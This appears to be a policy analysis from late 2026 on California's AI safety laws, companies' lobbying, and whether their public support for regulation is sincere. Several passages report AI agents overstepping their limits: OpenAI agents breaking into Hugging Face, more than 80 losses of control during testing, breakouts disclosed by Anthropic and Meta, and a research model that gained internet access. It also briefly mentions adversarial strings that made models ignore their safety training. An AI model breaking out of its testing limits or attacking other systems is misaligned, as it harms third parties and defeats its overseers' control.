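Chip shares fell 5.9% on the first trading day after Amodei's September essay, but rose 2.7% on November 30. His second essay asked for much stronger government powers, and by then Democrats were about to take control of Congress. If fear of legislation had driven the September sell-off, chip shares should have been vulnerable again. They may have held up because investors had already heard his argument, or because prices had fallen so far that buyers were returning. Nvidia's shares were then about 37% below their October record. Its leadership was also in turmoil, so its 1.4% gain is weak evidence of how investors viewed either essay.

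## Do the companies' words match their conduct?

We can learn little from share prices about what safety laws cost, so comparing what companies say about these laws with what happened next is more useful. Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that a frontier safety law would drive AI companies out of California, which we can partly check against later events. OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for safety laws, and critics suspect them of wanting rules that would shut out competitors. That suspicion is harder to test, but the companies' actions provide some evidence.

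### The forecast that AI companies would leave California

The consulting firm Encina Advisors made the main attempt at an economic argument that SB 1047 would drive AI companies out of California. In *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills*, dated August 12, 2024, it concluded that "substantial portions" of the state's AI-related industries would close or leave because of the bill. The trade group Chamber of Progress agreed in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, and OpenAI warned that engineers might leave. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a similar threat about Europe the year before and withdrawn it within two days.

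Encina did not say who funded its SB 1047 study. The California Foundation for Commerce and Education, a research group affiliated with the California Chamber of Commerce, lists the study among its own reports. The Chamber, which led the business coalition against the bill, publicized the findings in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*. Encina had also estimated job losses from earlier bills that the Chamber calls "job killers," according to the Chamber's *Economic Impact Study Estimates Job Losses*. The Chamber or its foundation therefore probably paid for the SB 1047 study, which is a good reason to check its assumptions but doesn't make it wrong.

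Encina argued that start-ups could not rely on the bill's $100 million threshold, and took its reasons from a page by Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against the bill. Encina repeated the firm's warning about growth in computing and objected that it was unclear which costs counted. The final text answered the second objection by counting only the cost of computing.

Encina's point about large developers was stronger. In 2023, researchers found nonsensical strings of text that could make ChatGPT, Claude and several other models ignore their safety training. A developer might therefore be unable to say that its model posed no unreasonable risk.

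But companies can worry about liability without deciding to move, and Encina did not survey them or estimate how many would leave. It said the losses were hard to quantify, then listed what California had at stake, including $1.86 billion a year in income tax from one "AI-related industry." That industry, research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, employed 111,259 people in the state. It includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but also thousands of laboratories that have nothing to do with AI. Encina also described a rise in the state's capital gains taxes from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as a 32% increase when it was 132%, and the Chamber repeated the mistake.

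Moving its headquarters out of California would not have helped a company much. Wiener pointed out at the time that SB 1047 applied to companies doing business in the state, wherever they were based, so a developer could have escaped the bill only by giving up its Californian customers.

### What happened after SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can know whether Encina was right that companies would leave because of it. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is only a partial test because it is much milder. Encina expected companies to leave mainly because of uncertainty about liability, and SB 53 created no new liability for catastrophes. If companies stayed, that is evidence against the general claim that frontier safety laws drive the industry away, but only weak evidence of how companies would respond to a stricter law.

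California companies had raised about $366 billion in venture capital by August 2026, according to Government Technology's *Billionaire Tax Threat Hasn't Stifled Venture Capital Investment*. Foley & Lardner's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom* notes that this was nearly twice the state's previous record for a full year. Half of it, about $183 billion, went to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that SB 53 regulates most heavily.

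California's share of American venture capital also grew, from 60% in 2025 to 85% in the first quarter of 2026 (Fox 2026, *Is California a Harbinger of the AI Job Disruption?*). Government Technology puts the share for the year to August at about 90%, but also says that California raised three times as much as all the other states combined, which would be 75%. Both figures are higher than the 2025 share.

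The boom has other causes, and California might have attracted even more money without the law. But SB 53 must have had a small effect compared with the appeal of the state's AI companies. Encina had also warned of lost tax revenue, but the state's revenue has risen so far. Taxes on stock market gains helped turn a forecast deficit of $12.6 billion into an expected surplus of $4.5 billion.

Companies are leaving California, but AI law doesn't seem to be the reason. The Los Angeles Times' *As companies move out of state* (2026) reports that more companies have left the state than moved in every year since 2014, with a net loss of 533 in 2023. Businesses that left complained about taxes, housing, energy and construction costs, and complex regulation in general. Fox Business' *California loses Fortune 500 crown to Texas as billionaire tax threat looms* links recent departures to a proposed wealth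 tax.

In July 2024, while legislators were considering SB 1047, Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and X would move to Texas. He called a law about schools and students' gender identity "the final straw," according to Fortune's *Musk is moving SpaceX and X to Texas* (2024). He supported SB 1047 the following month. SpaceX has since merged with xAI, so one frontier developer now belongs to a company that left California for reasons other than an AI law.

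A defender of Encina could instead point to the 107,900 technology jobs, about 11%, that Fox reports California has lost since August 2022. That decline began a year and a half before Wiener introduced SB 1047 and more than three years before SB 53 took effect.

### Plans, complaints and a lawsuit

SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety plans, but most of them already had one. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That month Anthropic became the first major company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported.

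The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, found that all five companies then published or updated fuller plans as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. But its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the plans as having "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

The first public complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards that its own safety plan required for such models. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work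 independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. OpenAI conceded that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for whether a model could do this.

OpenAI may have been right about what its staff meant when they wrote the plan. But a company that writes its own rules and then interprets them after a release can win almost any argument about whether it followed them. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

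California's most serious case against a frontier developer came later and relied on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in August, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on November 16. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

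Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how securely it tested its models. He alleges that hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts, which supports OpenAI's reply, but the reply doesn't address the charge that OpenAI misled the public.

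The lawsuit also weakens Encina's argument. Encina treated SB 1047 as the source of legal uncertainty for AI companies, but the state could sue OpenAI over a dangerous test without the bill. A law that spelled out developers' duties might have made OpenAI's legal position more predictable.

### Do large developers want rules that shut out rivals?

People who accuse the large developers of regulatory capture disagree about the remedy. Venture investors, and David Sacks when he was Trump's AI adviser, used the charge to argue for fewer rules. Max von Thun, director of the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute Europe, thinks governments rather than the companies should write the rules. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he warned against letting developers "form a safety cartel."

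OpenAI and Anthropic have an obvious commercial motive for wanting a slowdown. Chinese developers publish the weights of cheap models that customers can run on their own machines, and a Mozilla report in September estimated that the best open models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Both companies have warned officials about powerful Chinese models, and both called for a slowdown when those models were undercutting them on price. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing "very suspicious." But she and von Thun both believe the companies' safety concerns are genuine.

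The best reply is that much of what the two companies request would hurt them more than their cheapest competitors. Amodei's proposed waiting period would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. If the Americans' lead is four months, a 90-day wait could erase up to three-quarters of it. A cartel that restrained its members but not the cheapest producer would be a poor way to make money. American start-ups would mostly be exempt too, which Anthropic praised when it endorsed SB 53.

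The charge of self-interest is stronger when companies support rules aimed at their competitors. The bills to limit chip sales to China would raise Chinese developers' cost of catching up, and restrictions on open models would remove products that compete directly with ChatGPT and Claude. Safety could justify both measures. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, thinks the harm from open models stripped of their refusals outweighs their value to security researchers. But a company has reason to support these measures whether it wants to sell subscriptions or fears a bioweapon, so its support is weak evidence of its motive.

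### What research on capture has found

Regulatory capture can also produce too little regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would count as capture in the United States and how companies might bring them about. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that emphasized some goals at the expense of others. The investors have almost the opposite worry, that large companies want heavy rules in order to crush small ones.

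Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials take up. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned companies' influence on academic research, and nine mentioned managing the information that reaches officials. The Encina study is a good example of managing information, since the campaign against SB 1047 gave legislators an economic forecast with no estimate of its own.

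Interviews with seventeen experts can show how influence might work, but not how much it changed a law, and the experts may share the same assumptions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared American state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest had failed and that more modest ones resembling industry practice had become law. That fits the experts' concern, but it would also have happened if legislators had preferred rules they knew companies could follow. Illinois passed its audit law a month later with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, over the objections of most of the tech lobby, so the largest developers do not always push for the weakest version of a law.

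People who help to design the rules also move between government and the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists their new jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the expert group that Newsom set up after his veto, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen went to California's emergency office, which receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires. Some movement is unavoidable because few people understand frontier AI, and it can give regulators expertise they badly need. It also means that many of the people best able to criticize a safety plan have worked for the company that wrote it, or may want to.

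### The voluntary delays

A company gives better evidence of its beliefs by slowing its own work than by writing an essay, because slowing down costs money. On November 30, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited their companies' pauses when they called for stricter rules (Grande, 2026).

| Company | When, in 2026 | What it delayed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Work on its GPT-6 Astra model | Critical cybersecurity risk |
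| OpenAI | August, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models intended for release | Its agents' breakout |
| OpenAI | September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic | Fall, for at least six weeks | Training of its next frontier model | To improve security and alignment |

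The August entries come from The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which adds that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. The company continued other research and customer products, and released Astra in September. OpenAI described its September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

These delays were real but modest. If Anthropic's delay put off all its future profits by six weeks, and investors required a 10% annual return, the delay would cost about 1.1% of the company's value, or $16 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation. Unless a rival overtakes Anthropic in the meantime, the actual cost is probably much smaller, because the company could keep selling its existing models.

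Self-interest can also explain part of each delay. Anthropic told investors that it was making its weights harder to steal, and their theft would hurt the company as well as the public. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, and California was investigating, so carrying on as before would have been legally risky. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested, more cynically, that OpenAI could boast about how frighteningly well its unreleased models hacked and then take credit for slowing them down.

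A Google DeepMind employee told Dixit that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and asked whether xAI would ever do so voluntarily. If the employee is right about the leaders, a pause by one of them is weaker evidence of sincerity than the same pause by a company struggling to catch up.

### Softer in private

AI companies have several times lobbied privately for weaker rules than they called for in public. Anthropic drafted a bill that would have required the government to go to court to block a model, and six weeks later Amodei called for regulators who could block models themselves. In 2022 OpenAI asked EU officials to keep its models out of the high-risk category, and the next year Altman asked the US Senate to create a licensing agency.

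Some companies lobby through industry groups. Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, according to Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). These groups have other members, so their opposition doesn't prove that Meta itself opposed the bill. But a company can publicly disagree with its trade association, as Anthropic and OpenAI in effect did when they backed the Illinois audit.

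OpenAI took two positions on state law in one week of August 2026. On August 18 and 19 it asked Massachusetts legislators to drop outside evaluations of its models. On August 21 it asked California to toughen SB 53. The Hugging Face break-in had not triggered SB 53's reporting rules, and OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined an incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another party's security and compromise confidential information.

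Encode's Nathan Calvin welcomed the request, but found OpenAI's description of itself as a supporter of SB 53 "a little funny." Granting the request would have closed a real gap, but California's legislative session had only days left, so OpenAI ran little risk that legislators would act on it that year.

OpenAI's use of subpoenas did the most damage to its claim to support safety legislation. In August 2025, while Wiener was still negotiating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin's group, Encode, was one of the bill's three sponsors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Calvin said in October that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The company also subpoenaed several other nonprofits that had criticized it, including the Midas Project.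 Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists and congressional offices he had spoken to about its restructuring.

OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its legal fight with Musk, who was suing to stop it from changing its corporate structure. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Musk owned a competitor, so it was reasonable to ask whether he was paying them. Calvin said Musk was not funding Encode.

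Kwon's explanation covers the questions about money and the restructuring, but it doesn't explain well why OpenAI needed messages about SB 53, which was not at issue in Musk's suit. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great. Small nonprofits have to pay lawyers to answer such demands, so the subpoenas could discourage groups from supporting a bill even if OpenAI did not intend that.

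Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies "can’t complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails." This criticism fits OpenAI's conduct in 2025 better than its conduct by late 2026. By then OpenAI had backed audits in Illinois and in Congress, but it had also backed a liability shield in Illinois that Anthropic opposed.

### What would separate sincere support from strategic support?

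Loke thinks the companies have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety," and for now both motives usually lead them to the same position. Outsiders can learn which is stronger only when a rule would improve safety but hurt the company asking for it.

A change in who leads the AI race could test whether Amodei's support for a waiting period is sincere. A waiting period that applies equally to every company tends to keep the leaders ahead, so it benefits OpenAI and Anthropic while they lead. If Google or xAI overtook Anthropic, the same rule would make it harder for Anthropic to catch up. If Amodei still asked Congress for a waiting period then, it would be strong evidence that he believes in it. If he dropped the idea while the models were at least as dangerous, his critics would have been right to call his support strategic.

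A fixed cap on AI capability would stop the leading company while others catch up. OpenAI's proposed caps may demand less of a sacrifice, because they would rise for any developer that could show enough safeguards, and a leading company with a large safety team might pass each level first. Congress could test OpenAI's commitment by proposing a cap that an outside agency controls and that stays in place until the agency is satisfied.

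California will provide an earlier test. SB 53 requires the state to review the law every year, and legislators can take up OpenAI's amendment in 2027 with a full session ahead of them. If OpenAI wants the change, and not mainly credit for asking, it would find a legislator to introduce the amendment, lobby for it and keep supporting it if others added fines or outside testing, rather than let it drop.

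Companies could make this easier to judge by publishing the draft bills, amendments and letters they send to legislators. A developer whose private requests match its public essays would lose almost nothing by doing so.
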